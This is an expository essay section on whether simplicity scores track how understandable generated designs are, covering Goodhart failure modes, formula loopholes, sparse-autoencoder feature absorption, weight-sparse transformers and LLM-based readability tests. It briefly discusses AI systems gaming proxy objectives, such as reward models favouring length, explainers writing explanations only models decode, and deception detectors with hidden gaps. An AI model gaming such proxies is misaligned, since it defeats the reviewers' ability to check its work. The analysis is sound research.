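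The claim that study makes designs clear holds up well for Massalin's programs, which took a paragraph or a line of algebra to explain, and apparently for the detectors. Logic also offers some encouraging examples. *Investigations into Proof Structures* (2023) describes an axiom for the logic of "if ... then" that Jan Łukasiewicz found in 1936 and proved sufficient in 29 steps, without a computer. *Vanquishing the XCB Question* describes an 11-symbol axiom for the logic of "if and only if". The first proof that it was sufficient took 71 steps, which the researchers later cut to 25. Long machine-made proofs can therefore contain many unnecessary steps, although a short proof can still be hard to follow.

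The claim is much weaker for the evolved circuit and Wolfram's axiom. The circuit evolved in at most three weeks without human effort, but two specialists who examined it with a range of techniques couldn't find its timing mechanism. A computer can produce the axiom's proof in under a minute, but after 25 years the proof is still unexplained. A company that generates hundreds of designs a week can't rely on study that takes this long, even if the study would eventually succeed.

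A reviewer needs an explanation of Thompson's circuit more than a mathematician needs one of Wolfram's proof, because the circuit can't be tested completely. A computer can check every step of the proof, so a mathematician can safely use the result without knowing why it is true. The sign program has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a modern computer could try them all within minutes. But the circuit's temperature, supply voltage and differences between chips can vary in endless combinations. Thompson planned to evolve future circuits on about ten chips under different conditions, but he acknowledged that this couldn't cover every combination.

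The table lists the cause of opacity in each case and what a size score misses.

| Cause of opacity | Case | What a size score misses |
|---|---|---|
| One element has several jobs | Sign program | What the carry flag means after each instruction |
| The description leaves out physics that the design uses | Evolved circuit | Temperature, stray charge and effects between unconnected cells |
| A short statement has distant consequences | Single axiom | The number of steps between the axiom and the laws it implies |
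| Idle parts hide the working ones | Gravitational-wave detectors | Whether a physicist can recognise what the remaining parts do |

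## What happens when a simplicity score is optimised

Most experiments on size and understanding used designs that researchers had picked or generated at random. A design generator instead searches for the designs with the best scores, and a simplicity score that tracks comprehensibility well among ordinary designs may track it badly among the winners of a search. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its link with the goal:

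- **Regressional:** Choosing the highest score also favours designs whose scores are flattering by chance.
- **Extremal:** The search reaches designs unlike the ones on which anyone checked the score.
- **Causal:** Changing the score directly leaves out whatever made it a good guide.
- **Adversarial:** Somebody with a different goal exploits the score.

### The best of 1,000 designs

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 designs that all work, and that simplicity score and comprehensibility are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve) with a correlation of 0.7. That figure is plausible because size correlated more strongly than this with difficulty ratings in Icke and Rosenberg's experiment, and less strongly with answer times in Piltaver's.

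The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The expected comprehensibility of the design with that score is 0.7 × 3.24 = 2.27 standard deviations above the mean. The table repeats the calculation for other search sizes.

| Designs searched | Winner's score | Winner's comprehensibility | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 0.46 |
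| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.40 | 1.46 |

The shortfall arises because a winning score is partly due to luck. For example, one amplifier may have fewer parts than another only because the resistance it needs is available as a standard component, while the other needs two resistors in series. This difference has no bearing on which amplifier is clearer, but it gives the first a better score when parts are counted.

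Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this effect. It is fairly harmless, though, because the winner's comprehensibility keeps rising as the search grows. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional failure the easiest kind to beat, since Bayesian statistics can correct for it. Here the correction multiplies each score by 0.7. That gives the designer a more realistic expectation of the winner's comprehensibility, but the same design still wins because every score shrinks in proportion.

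### Beyond the designs anyone has tested

Only about one design in 1,700 scores at least 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. Icke and Rosenberg tested 25 formulas, and the simplest of 25 random designs would typically score about 2 standard deviations above it. The calculation above assumes that the pattern continues beyond that range.

Suppose instead that one design in 1,000 gets an enormous simplicity score through a loophole but has only average comprehensibility. A study of 25 random designs has a 2.5% chance of including such a design, so researchers would probably still report a correlation of about 0.7. But beyond some point, a larger search would select a less comprehensible design on average. The top-scoring design's expected comprehensibility would be 1.59 standard deviations above the mean in a search of 100 designs, 0.83 in a search of 1,000, and almost zero in a search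 of 10,000.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome of optimising a proxy depends on the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and goal, meaning how often the two are very far apart. Over-optimising is useless under the weak form of Goodhart's law and harmful under the strong form, which long tails favour. A correlation measured on typical designs gives little information about the tail.

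### A formula that fits any data

Node count has a loophole of this kind. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, derives a formula that can reproduce any finite list of numbers between 0 and 1:

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) arcsin √θ)

Here x is the position in the list (0, 1, 2 and so on), τ is the number of bits of accuracy per value, and θ is a constant chosen to fit the data. Mother Jones' *how to draw an elephant using trigonometry* (2018) describes a one-parameter equation by Steven Piantadosi that also fits any set of points, including a scatterplot of an elephant.

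The method stores the whole list in the digits of one number. In binary, with two digits each, the values 0.75, 0.25 and 0.5 are .11, .01 and .10. Joined in order, they make .110110, which starts with the first value. Doubling a binary number moves its digits one place to the left, so doubling twice and dropping the whole-number part leaves .0110, which starts with the second value. Doing the same again leaves .10, the third value.

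Boué uses a sine to avoid having to drop the whole-number part. The value of sin²(2πa) doesn't change when a rises by a whole number, so the derivation can go as follows:

1. Convert each data value y into a = arcsin(√y) / 2π, so that sin²(2πa) gives y back.
2. Write each a with τ binary digits and string them all together into one number, A.
3. To recover value number x, calculate sin²(2π × 2^(xτ) × A). The factor 2^(xτ) moves the right digits to the front.
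4. Let θ = sin²(2πA). Then 2πA = arcsin √θ, and substituting this into step 3 gives the formula.

Cutting off each a after τ binary digits changes it by less than 1/2^τ. Since sin²(2πa) changes at most 2π times as fast as a, each resulting value is within 2π/2^τ of the original. At 8 bits, this bound is about 0.025.

To encode 100 data points at 8 bits each, θ needs 800 bits, or about 240 decimal digits. The formula has 11 nodes, half the average size of GESR's formulas, however many points it stores.

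Nobody could learn anything about the data from this formula. Boué encoded 95 daily values of the S&P 500 share index in about 760 bits, and the predictions were random from the 96th day onwards. Checking the predictions against test data would reveal this failure immediately. Ordinary software also limits the method, because a standard floating-point constant holds about 53 bits, enough for only six points at this accuracy.

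Test data can't rule out a memorised design when the specification already covers every case. Suppose a control circuit has eight inputs, and a generator has to minimise the part count. A memory chip that stores all 256 outputs would pass every test and, as a single part, score better than any arrangement of gates. But a reviewer would learn nothing from it about why each output is right.

Counting the digits of constants towards the score, as Bartlett and colleagues do, stops the formula from scoring well. A plain list of the 100 values takes 800 bits. The formula needs 800 bits for θ and roughly 40 more for its symbols, so it scores worse than the list, and any law that compresses the data scores better than both. Boué similarly concludes that description length is a better guide to a model's complexity than the number of parameters.

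The description length still doesn't reflect how unfamiliar the operations are, whether the design relies on physics outside the description (as in Thompson's circuit), or how much work it takes to figure out what a short rule produces. A constant that every physicist would recognise also adds the same length as an arbitrary one with as many digits.

### When people write the short designs

Causal failures can occur when the same factor improves both the score and the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a scoring program may learn to reward length. Selecting answers by that score then gives longer answers that are no better.

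The same could happen with circuits. An engineer who recognises a parity problem can solve it with a few XOR gates and explain what each is for. Her insight makes the circuit both small and clear, so among circuits designed by engineers like her, the smaller ones will tend to be clearer. A generator can reach the same gate count without the insight, for instance by making one gate serve two unrelated purposes. The correlation in the engineers' circuits wouldn't then apply to the generator's.

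Manheim and Garrabrant also describe setting the metric directly without affecting anything else. For example, redrawing three parts of a machine as one lowers the part count without changing the machine.

Adversarial failures involve another party. Suppose a company pays a supplier a bonus for control programs with fewer than 20 blocks. The supplier could define a new block that contains 50 of the old ones and collect the bonus without simplifying anything. Manheim and Garrabrant call responses like this cobra effects, after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to claim a reward for dead ones.

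An ordinary search program has no goal apart from its objective, so for now anyone deliberately manipulating a simplicity score is more likely to be a supplier or a team that wants a good published score. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* said the models in its experiments were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, but that it was entirely plausible later systems could.

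### Where the complexity goes

When a generator minimises one count, complexity can move to something outside the count.

| Count | Where complexity can move | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | Nested functions | e^(sin √x) has fewer nodes than 7x² + 3x + 5 |
| Nodes or parameters | Digits of a constant | θ stores 100 data points |
| Parts | Geometry of each part | GE's nozzle tip is one piece with internal channels |
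| Symbols or blocks | Unusual primitives | One new block contains 50 old ones |
| Parts | Tighter tolerances | Two shafts have to line up without a flexible coupling |

Removing a part can shift complexity into the tolerances. For example, a flexible coupling between a motor and a pump might take up 0.5 mm of misalignment. Removing the coupling saves a part, but the shafts may then have to line up to within 0.02 mm, which adds a critical dimension to the drawing. A reviewer could easily overlook that dimension because it looks like all the others, whereas a coupling is a visible reminder that alignment matters.

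The constant θ has an even tighter tolerance. An error in its 20th decimal digit would spoil every data point after about the eighth.

Someone can prune idle parts, as in the gravitational-wave detectors, without moving complexity elsewhere. Complexity is more likely to move when the generator removes a working part, because the design still has to meet its specification. Nobody seems to have measured how often each kind of displacement happens in practice.

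### Sparse features with hidden gaps

Neural network researchers have trained systems on a simplicity score and examined the results. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Each number usually helps represent many unrelated concepts, which makes the lists hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few entries, called latents, from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each latent will represent one concept.

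Training a sparse autoencoder minimises the error in reconstructing the activations plus λ times a penalty that generally rises with the number of active latents. This has the form error + λ × complexity, with sparsity used as a proxy for readability. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the error term is directly tied to the behaviour of the language model. It also lists several side effects of the penalty. For instance, a latent for punctuation may split into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general.

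Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, identified a less visible problem, which they call feature absorption. The word "short" starts with S, so a readable dictionary would activate both a "short" latent and a "starts with S" latent. But the autoencoder can encode the first letter in the "short" latent and leave the "starts with S" latent off. The reconstruction is just as good, with one fewer active latent.

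The team first showed the effect with four artificial features, one active 25% of the time and each of the others 5%. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When the team made one of the rarer features occur only with the common one, the common feature's latent stopped activating whenever that rarer feature was present. This lowers the average number of active latents by an eighth, from 0.40 to 0.35.

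In Google's language model Gemma 2 2B, one latent seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines missed words and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1). But it didn't respond to "short". Switching off a separate latent for "short" affected the model's ability to name that word's first letter far more than switching off any other latent. Once the part of the "short" latent that pointed in the "starts with S" direction was removed, switching it off no longer had this effect.

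Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. Sparser and wider autoencoders had more of it. They think their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases in which a single latent clearly takes over.

Absorption leaves a latent with a short, clear explanation but exceptions the reader can't predict. For a safety reviewer, this could be worse than an unreadable latent, because if she relied on a latent that seemed to detect deceptive behaviour, she would have no reason to look for the cases it missed.

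Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for a related effect, in which specific concepts such as apple, banana and pear collapse into one shared latent for fruit. They calculate how large the penalty must be for this to happen. Suppose k specific concepts are active, and leaving out the details of each adds α² to the error. One shared latent then costs λ + kα², while separate latents cost kλ. The shared latent is cheaper when

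λ > α²k / (k − 1)

For three fruits and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. In 30 synthetic settings, the formula predicted the switch to within 15%. A designer who raised λ past the threshold to get a simpler description would lose the distinction between the fruits.

Chanin and colleagues doubt that adjusting an autoencoder's size or sparsity is enough to solve the problem. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) instead changes the training to disrupt patterns of words that occur together. This reduced absorption in two language models and improved other measures. The paper attributes absorption to training objectives that don't constrain the autoencoder enough to keep it from learning shortcuts.

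### Networks with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had more success with a different kind of sparsity. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. A weight sets the strength of one connection, so a weight of zero means no connection. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

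The team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each one, a pruning program searched for the smallest circuit inside the model that could still perform the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models of similar overall ability.

Gao and colleagues write that "circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability", so they also studied three circuits by hand, spending about a researcher-day on each. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and one later in the network copies the type of mark to where the string has to close.

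The second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The team realised that a very long list would dilute this average, and predicted that the model would then close a nested list with too few brackets. Both the model and ordinary models of similar ability made this error. This is strong evidence that the team understood the circuit, because it used its explanation to predict a failure outside the cases it had studied.

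The result is limited evidence for complexity penalties. The team chose the three circuits because they looked simple, and the people who explained them had also built the models. The bracket circuit has hundreds of connections to the rest of the network, and the team thinks it would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance. Some concepts were still spread over several nodes. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as comparably capable ordinary models, so the team doesn't expect to train leading models this way.

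The number of nonzero weights also leaves out part of a network's description length, because it doesn't count the bits needed to specify which weights are nonzero. If the total number of weights grows a thousandfold, each nonzero weight needs about 10 more bits for its position. When the team enlarged a model but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, the model became more capable and its circuits shrank. Description length therefore rose while circuit size fell, so the two measures of simplicity gave opposite results.

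*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. This supports the idea that sparsity makes models easier to understand, although someone can understand each weight without seeing what the weights do together.

The results may be better because the penalty applies to the network itself. An autoencoder only describes another network, and absorption improves the description's score without changing that network. In a weight-sparse model, a missing connection can't carry information. Gao and colleagues also found that disabling everything outside a circuit preserved the model's performance on the task, while disabling the circuit severely harmed it.

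### Keeping the score useful

Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, discusses ways to limit Goodhart failures, mainly in organisations. Several of them also apply to design generators.

A designer can use several measures at once to catch designs that do well on only one. The one-parameter formula, for example, has few nodes, but its constant has many digits and its error on test data is high. Manheim warns that adding measures doesn't help if the same trick works on all of them, just as testing students in more subjects doesn't stop them from cheating. Node count, part count and description length share the weakness that none of them depends on the reader. Even the difficulty score that Virgolin and his colleagues fitted to people's answers has no term for the digits in a constant.

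A designer can also set a limit on the simplicity score instead of minimising it. Suppose the designer accepts any design in the simplest 10% and picks one at random. In the well-behaved example with a correlation of 0.7, its expected comprehensibility would be 1.23 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.27 for the best of 1,000, but the limit protects much better against loopholes. If one design in 1,000 exploits a loophole, such designs make up only about 1% of those accepted, whereas a search for the simplest of 10,000 designs would almost certainly select one.

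Designers rarely pick at random. If they take the most accurate design that meets the limit, the generator still searches for loopholes, now to improve accuracy. The one-parameter formula, for example, would easily meet a limit of 25 nodes. Limits can also become targets. Manheim cites airlines, which try to schedule crews as close as possible to the legal maximum duty hours. A limit on size therefore works better alongside a limit on error, so that the generator stops once a design is accurate enough.

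The most direct remedy is to test how well people understand the designs and to keep the results out of the generator's objective. A company could plant faults in a sample of generated designs and measure how many its engineers find. Like test data in statistics, the results would show whether the complexity penalty is working without giving the generator anything new to exploit.

The company can easily lose this separation by adjusting its penalty after every round until the engineers do better, which makes the test part of the objective. Manheim notes a similar problem with secret metrics, which people gradually work out from the rewards, and suggests that such metrics work best when used once and then changed, as with exam papers. The company would need new designs and new faults for each round, and preferably engineers who hadn't seen the earlier ones.

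Such tests take up a lot of engineers' time, so a company could run only a few. It would learn the most by including the designs with the best simplicity scores, because the generator will choose those and earlier experiments provide the least evidence about them.

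## Measures that take the reader into account

Planted-fault tests take too many engineer-hours to run on every design, so a design generator still needs a score that a computer can calculate. This score can take the reader into account by counting familiar parts as single units, being fitted to one user's choices, or using a language model as a stand-in reader. A designer can also leave the design as it is and add an explanation.

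### Length in the reader's vocabulary

An engineer who knows amplifiers reads one as a single chunk, so a length measured in her vocabulary should count it as one symbol. Measuring length this way requires working out what she knows. In *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, Schmid, Zeller and colleagues define a name in a logic program as public for a group if everyone in the group already knows what it means, and private otherwise. "Father" is public for almost any group, while a machine-generated name such as "p1" is private.

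A computer can also extend the vocabulary, which researchers call library learning. It searches a collection of designs for a recurring fragment, defines it once, and replaces each copy with a name. If this shortens the total description, the fragment joins the library and the search continues. *Turning 30* (2020), which covers programs that learn logical rules from examples, reports that inventing new relations in a similar way makes the learned programs smaller and more accurate, benefits that don't depend on a human reader.

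Schmid and colleagues' programs define family relationships. Without a word for "parent", the definition of a great-grandparent needs eight rules, one for each combination of mothers and fathers over three generations. Each rule has 12 symbols (four relation names with two variables each), so the program has 96. With "parent" available, the program has 24 symbols, 12 for a single great-grandparent rule and 12 to define a parent as a mother or a father.

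The table gives the lengths of all four programs, counted from the printed versions. The last column gives the average number of questions students answered correctly, calculated from the published group averages.

| Program | Written out | With "parent" defined | If the reader knows "parent" | Score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 | 21 | 9 | 5.7 |
| Grandparent | 36 | 21 | 9 | 5.9 |
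| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 | 12 | 6.2 |
| Ancestor | 30 | 27 | 15 | 4.2 |

The saving grows quickly, because without "parent" each extra generation doubles the number of rules. A definition reaching ten generations back would take 33,792 symbols without "parent" and 45 with it. For a grandfather, defining "parent" makes the program longer, as defining XOR did for two-bit parity. But if all four programs share one definition, their total length falls from 180 symbols to 57. Measured this way, the length of a design depends on which other designs the reader has already learned.

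### Do new names help?

The 78 students who answered the questions were studying cognitive science and had taken a course in Prolog, the language of the programs. Some saw the words "mother" and "father", and others saw "q1" and "q2". Each student saw two of the four programs with the extra relation for "parent", which was always named "p1".

Familiar words raised the average score on every program, but the difference was significant only for the grandfather program. The extra relation had no general benefit. It came closest to helping on the great-grandparent program, where it removed three quarters of the symbols, but the gain of about 1.6 questions appeared in only one of the conditions and was not significant (p = 0.09).

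The ancestor program was the hardest, although it had less than a third as many symbols as the longest one. It defines an ancestor as a parent or a parent of an ancestor, so the reader has to apply the same rule repeatedly. But every student did this program last, so tiredness may have lowered the scores.

Students who could say what a program meant did better on the questions. For the ancestor program, they averaged 5.8 correct answers, against 3.1 for those who named it wrongly. But asking students to name a program before answering didn't generally help, so finding the right name may be more a sign of understanding than a cause of it.

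These results are consistent with Lage and colleagues' finding that new intermediate concepts slow readers down. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) also reports that people were less satisfied when rules named a new concept instead of writing it out. By Lage and colleagues' estimates, a new concept adds about six seconds and each extra line adds about one. The "parent" relation removes five lines from the great-grandparent program, so it would save about as much time as it adds. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different materials.

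In these experiments, the names were new to the reader. A familiar name should shorten the text without giving the reader another idea to process, the drawback that *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) describes. This is the best argument for measuring length in the reader's vocabulary. The evidence is still indirect and comes mainly from the benefit of words like "mother" here and "rice" in the function-structure study.

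A generator that minimises this length could fill its library with fragments that save symbols but mean nothing to anyone. A penalty for each definition discourages this, and the designer can also fix the list of familiar parts before the search starts. The length would still not depend on the order in which the reader meets the definitions, although Ai and Langer (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, found that people understood concepts better when they learned them in order of increasing complexity.

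### A score trained by one user

How readable a formula is to a particular person depends on more than which of its parts are familiar. In *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021) proposed learning the readability score from the person who will use the formula. Virgolin's earlier survey equation describes the average person, so it may suit an individual badly.

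Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues, in *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models*, later tested a more general version:

1. A genetic programming search starts with 200 random formulas and runs for 50 generations, or about ten minutes.
2. Meanwhile, the user repeatedly sees two formulas from the current population and clicks on the one she finds more interpretable.
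3. A neural network gives every formula a score. After each click, the program adjusts the network to favour the user's choice.
4. In each generation, the search recalculates the scores and looks for the best trade-offs between score and accuracy.

The adjustment in step 3 reduces the quantity

L = p × (score of formula 1 − score of formula 2)

where p is −1 if the user chose formula 1 and 1 if she chose formula 2. Suppose the network scores the formulas 0.2 and 0.5, but the user prefers the first. Then L is −1 × (0.2 − 0.5) = 0.3. Lowering L means raising the first score or reducing the second.

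The network can't learn much from a few clicks, so Nadizar and colleagues gave it a simple summary of each formula: how often each operation and variable occurs, the number of constants, and three measures of the tree's shape. They also trained it beforehand on 20 pairs ranked by the survey equation.

The first experiments replaced the user with computer programs that applied a fixed preference. The network easily learned a preference for fewer nodes. It needed a more detailed summary and many more answers to learn a preference that depended on the exact position of each symbol. Asking about the formulas whose scores were least certain worked better than asking random questions, but only after 200 to 400 answers.

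Then 42 students of engineering, computer science and AI used the system on two datasets, one on Boston house prices and one on the energy needed to heat buildings. Afterwards they compared formulas from their own search with formulas of similar accuracy from searches that had used node count or the survey equation, without knowing which were which. On average, they preferred the non-personalised formulas.

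Nadizar and colleagues suggest that the students gave too little feedback. The students barely reached 50 clicks per search, and in the simulations the network usually ranked formulas poorly with fewer than that. Users of the 2021 version gave about 100 answers and tended to prefer their personalised formulas. That version also used a smaller summary designed for formulas, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the extra clicks. The unpaid students weren't experts on houses or heating, and an engineer choosing a formula for her own work might click more carefully.

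Even a well-trained network would predict only which formula the user prefers. The earlier experiments on ratings give good reason not to assume that she can find the faults in a formula she prefers.

The method has some protection against over-optimisation because the user judges formulas from the search while it is running. If the search starts to exploit a loophole, she may see the resulting formulas and reject them. But the network can learn only from what its summary includes. If a formula contained a 240-digit constant, a user would reject it at a glance, but the summary would count one constant, the same as for the number 2.

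### A language model as the reader

A language model could test far more designs than a person could. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) proposed a score called LINT. One copy of a language model reads a program and explains it in plain language. A second copy tries to write a program from the explanation. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how similarly the two programs behave.

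The first copy could bypass the test by dictating the program line by line, so its instructions forbid this and ban programming jargon. A third copy checks for jargon. The second copy's output varies between attempts, so it writes five programs and only the best one counts.

Bashir and colleagues tested the score with GPT-4 on ten ordinary C programs, for tasks such as sorting a list and playing noughts and crosses. GPT-4 rebuilt all ten and scored 1.0. The score fell to 0 on programs for the same tasks that had won a contest for the most obscure code. A size penalty would have favoured the obscure program in at least one case, because the ordinary program for listing subsets takes 13 lines and the obscure one takes 4.

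The second experiment used 20 computer-generated strategies for the war game MicroRTS. The team made them harder to read by adding lines that had no effect on play. The table shows how often the rebuilt strategy chose the same action as the original and how often it got the same result against ten opponents.

| Program that GPT-4 had to explain | Same action | Same result |
|---|---|---|
| Original strategy | 94.5% | 84.0% |
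| With 10 useless lines | 86.6% | 70.5% |
| With 23 useless lines | 73.2% | 49.0% |
| No explanation, another of the 20 strategies picked at random | 73.3% | 61.5% |

The explanation with 23 useless lines was no more informative than a random strategy from the same collection. However, a plain line count would have ranked the three versions in the same order, so this experiment doesn't show that LINT is a better measure than size.

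No people took part in either experiment. Bashir and colleagues assumed that obscured programs are harder for people to understand, which is reasonable for the contest winners. They warn that GPT-4 may have more information about this kind of game than a beginner who wants to learn from the strategies, and that it may fail on an unfamiliar programming language that a specialist reads easily. A more capable model might also explain the contest programs, which would raise their scores from 0 without making them any easier for people to understand.

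One of the published explanations shows how a model could succeed where a person would fail. It says that a unit that can't train workers should "remain idle" and guard the base, but both the original program and the rebuilt one tell the unit to attack any enemy within range. The second copy of GPT-4 may have inferred the attack rule from the description of the programming language, which it also received. A player who had only the explanation would probably leave the unit idle.

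The rebuilt strategy also lost the original's rule to train workers first. It played the same way only because the player has too few resources at the start to do anything else. With more resources, the two programs might behave differently, and a reviewer needs to know about such cases.

Bashir and colleagues advise against using LINT as an objective, since the explainer could stop following its instructions and write explanations that people can't interpret. Two copies of one model may already share patterns of wording that people don't use. A designer could reduce this risk by using a different model to rebuild the program, but both models could still have information that the reviewer doesn't.

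### Explaining a formula instead of shortening it

LINT uses an explanation to score a design. *Evolving Explanations* (Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler, 2026) uses a similar check to produce an explanation of a formula for the reader, without changing the formula. One language model explains the formula at the simplest of five levels, and another tries to recover the formula from the explanation. If the second model fails, the first tries again at the next level.

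The table illustrates the levels with an invented formula for the heat lost through a wall, 4w − 0.5wi, where w is the wall's area and i is the thickness of its insulation.

| Level | What the explanation adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Overall trend | Heat loss rises with area and falls with insulation |
| 1 | Each term and its direction | One term raises the loss with area, and another lowers it with area and insulation |
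| 2 | Relative size of effects | The area term is the larger one |
| 3 | Curves and interactions | Insulation saves more heat on a larger wall |
| 4 | Every term in full | Each square metre loses 4 watts, less 0.5 watts per centimetre of insulation |

An explanation passes if the recovered formula differs from the original by at most 2% of the standard deviation of the predicted quantity at each of 200 test points. Of 250 runs on formulas from PySR, 84% ended with an explanation that passed, and 57% passed at level 0 or 1.

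That success rate is surprisingly high for such simple explanations. In the example, nobody could recover the 4 and the 0.5 from the level 1 sentence. Explanations that passed at that level presumably included numbers or restated much of the formula. Mayrhuber and colleagues describe no rule against this, and an explanation that only put the formula into words would pass. If the second model failed to recover the formula on its first attempt, it could also receive its wrong answer and the size of the error, which a human reader wouldn't have.

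The level a formula needed was only weakly related to its node count (r = 0.28), which accounted for about 8% of the variation. For four of the five datasets, the level varied more between repeated attempts to explain the same formula than between attempts on different formulas, so it depended more on chance in a particular run than on how hard the formula was.

A faithful explanation can also describe a bad formula. On one dataset, the correct formula was √(x₀² + (x₁x₂ − 1/(x₁x₃))²), but PySR found x₁x₂, which fits almost as well (R² = 0.997). Every explanation of the short formula passed. Mayrhuber and colleagues point out that an expert would have found the missing structure meaningful. On another dataset, the formulas fitted poorly (R² between 0.12 and 0.30), but 90% of the runs still passed.

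The method's main advantage is that it does not constrain the design, so a generator can keep a part that makes the design clearer. The reader can look at the full formula whenever the explanation seems too vague. Layers also suit mixed groups of readers. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that different scientists may need different explanations.

Mayrhuber and colleagues leave testing on people to future work. Such tests could use a standard from 1988, when the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed that the strongest kind of machine learning should teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than they could by studying the data alone. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, Muggleton and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2018, with a rule from a program that learns logical definitions. They disguised the grandparent relation as a chemistry problem,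 and only one of 22 students found the rule from examples. The other 21 averaged 1.8 correct answers out of 7 before they saw the program's rule and 5.2 afterwards.

Explanations written by language models haven't done as well. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) concludes that they don't yet suffice for teaching people an active learning strategy. Citing earlier research on people learning a game, Ai and Langer report that machine-made explanations can do harm.

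### Comparing the measures with planted faults

Suppose a company applies all four measures to the pump controller, which has no check for a broken sensor. Adding the check would make the rule longer in any vocabulary. A user who clicks on whichever version is easier to follow will probably choose the one without the check. A language model could explain the faulty rule well enough for another model to rebuild it exactly, including the fault, and the rule would get a perfect score.

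A design can be clear and wrong, so this isn't necessarily a failure. A useful measure would give better scores to designs in which engineers find more of the faults. None of these studies tested that, so the planted-fault test remains the standard for checking their measures.

The test needs many reviews when the difference in detection rates is small. Suppose engineers find a planted fault in 50% of reviews of one version of a design and 65% of reviews of another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 170 reviews of each version, or 340 engineer-hours in total if a review takes an hour. If the rates are 50% and 80%, about 39 reviews of each version are enough. Counting false alarms requires additional reviews of sound designs.

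| Measure | Cost | Evidence from readers | What optimisation could exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in the reader's vocabulary | Very low, once someone has listed what the reader knows | Familiar words helped somewhat, but new private names mostly didn't | Named fragments that save symbols and mean nothing |
| User-trained score | About ten minutes of the user's time per search | 42 students preferred formulas from standard scores | Anything missing from the network's summary |
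| Language-model reader | A few model runs per program | None | Explanations that only a model can decode |
| Layered explanation | About five minutes of computing per explanation | None | Explanations that restate the formula |
| Planted faults | Tens to hundreds of engineer-hours per comparison | Direct measure of performance | Faults of a kind that nobody planted |

Schmid and colleagues' paper happens to contain a realistic fault for such a test. The grandfather program that uses "parent" should define X as the father of a parent of Y. The printed version swaps the two relations, so it describes any grandparent on the father's side, including a grandmother. If the students saw it in this form, the error may help explain why only 28 of the 78 named the grandfather program correctly, compared with 50 for the grandparent program. The correct and printed versions both have 21 symbols, and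 a language model could explain and rebuild either one. A reader can catch the mistake only if she knows what the program is for and checks the rule against that purpose.
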